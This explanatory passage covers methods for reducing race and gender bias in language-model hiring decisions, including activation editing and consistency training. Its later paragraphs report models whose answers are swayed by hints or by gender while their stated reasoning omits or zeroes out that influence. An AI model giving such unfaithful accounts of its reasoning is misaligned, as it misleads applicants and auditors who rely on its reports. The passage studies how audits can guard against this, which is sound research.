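Karvonen and Marks change the model's internal numbers instead of the application. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about white people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the averages gives a direction that represents race inside the model, and they found a direction for gender in the same way. They then adjusted the activations at every layer:

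v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here v is the original list, u is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and v·u measures how far v lies along u. b is halfway between the two groups' averages along u. If texts about one group average 3 and texts about the other average 7, then b is 5, and the edit moves every text to 5 along u and changes nothing else.

The researchers tested this on four open models, in the realistic settings where instructions against discrimination had failed. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, down from original gaps of up to 11 or 12 points. A gap of 2.5 points would still amount to 2,500 decisions in 100,000 applications.

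They had found the directions using short invented scenarios that signalled race by name. The edit also reduced bias in résumés that instead mentioned a college, either a historically Black one such as Howard or Morehouse or a mostly white one such as Georgetown or Emory. This helps answer the objection that the model might have been responding to a college's prestige or location rather than to race. If it had been, an edit based on race would probably have had less effect.

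The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than 0.5 points for Mistral Small and Gemma 2, but by 1.1 points for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. It also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a commercial model cannot apply it. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders, and the method would need further work to cover attributes with more than two values.

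Training can also reduce an influence. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) trains a model to reason the same way whether or not a prompt contains a biasing cue. Training against one kind of cue also reduced biased reasoning for eight others. But the method needs a version of the prompt without the cue. A developer can remove a name from a résumé, but it is harder to remove every language, college or hobby that might suggest someone's ethnicity.

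### Admitting a factor or ignoring it

Both approaches can produce a faithful explanation, but they affect applicants differently. In the lending example, a letter that states the different income requirements is faithful, but the applicant with an income of 4 still does not get the loan. If the lender instead removed the group's influence, everyone would face the same income requirement and the letter would no longer need to mention the group. Depending on the requirement, the refused applicant might get a loan or some applicants in group A might lose theirs.

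Mentioning a factor that affected a decision is more useful when the decision-maker may legitimately consider it. For example, an employer might have good reason to prefer fluent English, and a candidate would benefit from knowing this. If race affected the decision, an honest explanation gives the applicant evidence of discrimination but does not stop it. A faithfulness score can rise either because the explanation now names race or because race no longer affects the decision, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

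Telling a model to ignore a factor may make it less likely to mention that factor, even when the factor still changes its answer. On questions with planted hints, Luo and colleagues instructed two models to disregard the user's opinion and decide on the evidence. Among the cases where the hint still changed the answer, the share in which Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged it fell from 22.5% to 1.9%, and Gemma 4 12B's fell from 12% to zero. The instruction may also have stopped some hints from working. Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts all contained instructions against discrimination, which may help explain why they found no mention of race or gender.

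An auditor therefore cannot use a model's account to decide what to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* considers auditors who test each factor in proportion to the importance the model reports. They would rarely or never test gender in the DeepSeek case, because the model reported gender's importance as zero. The paper solves this by giving every factor a minimum chance of being tested, whatever its reported importance.
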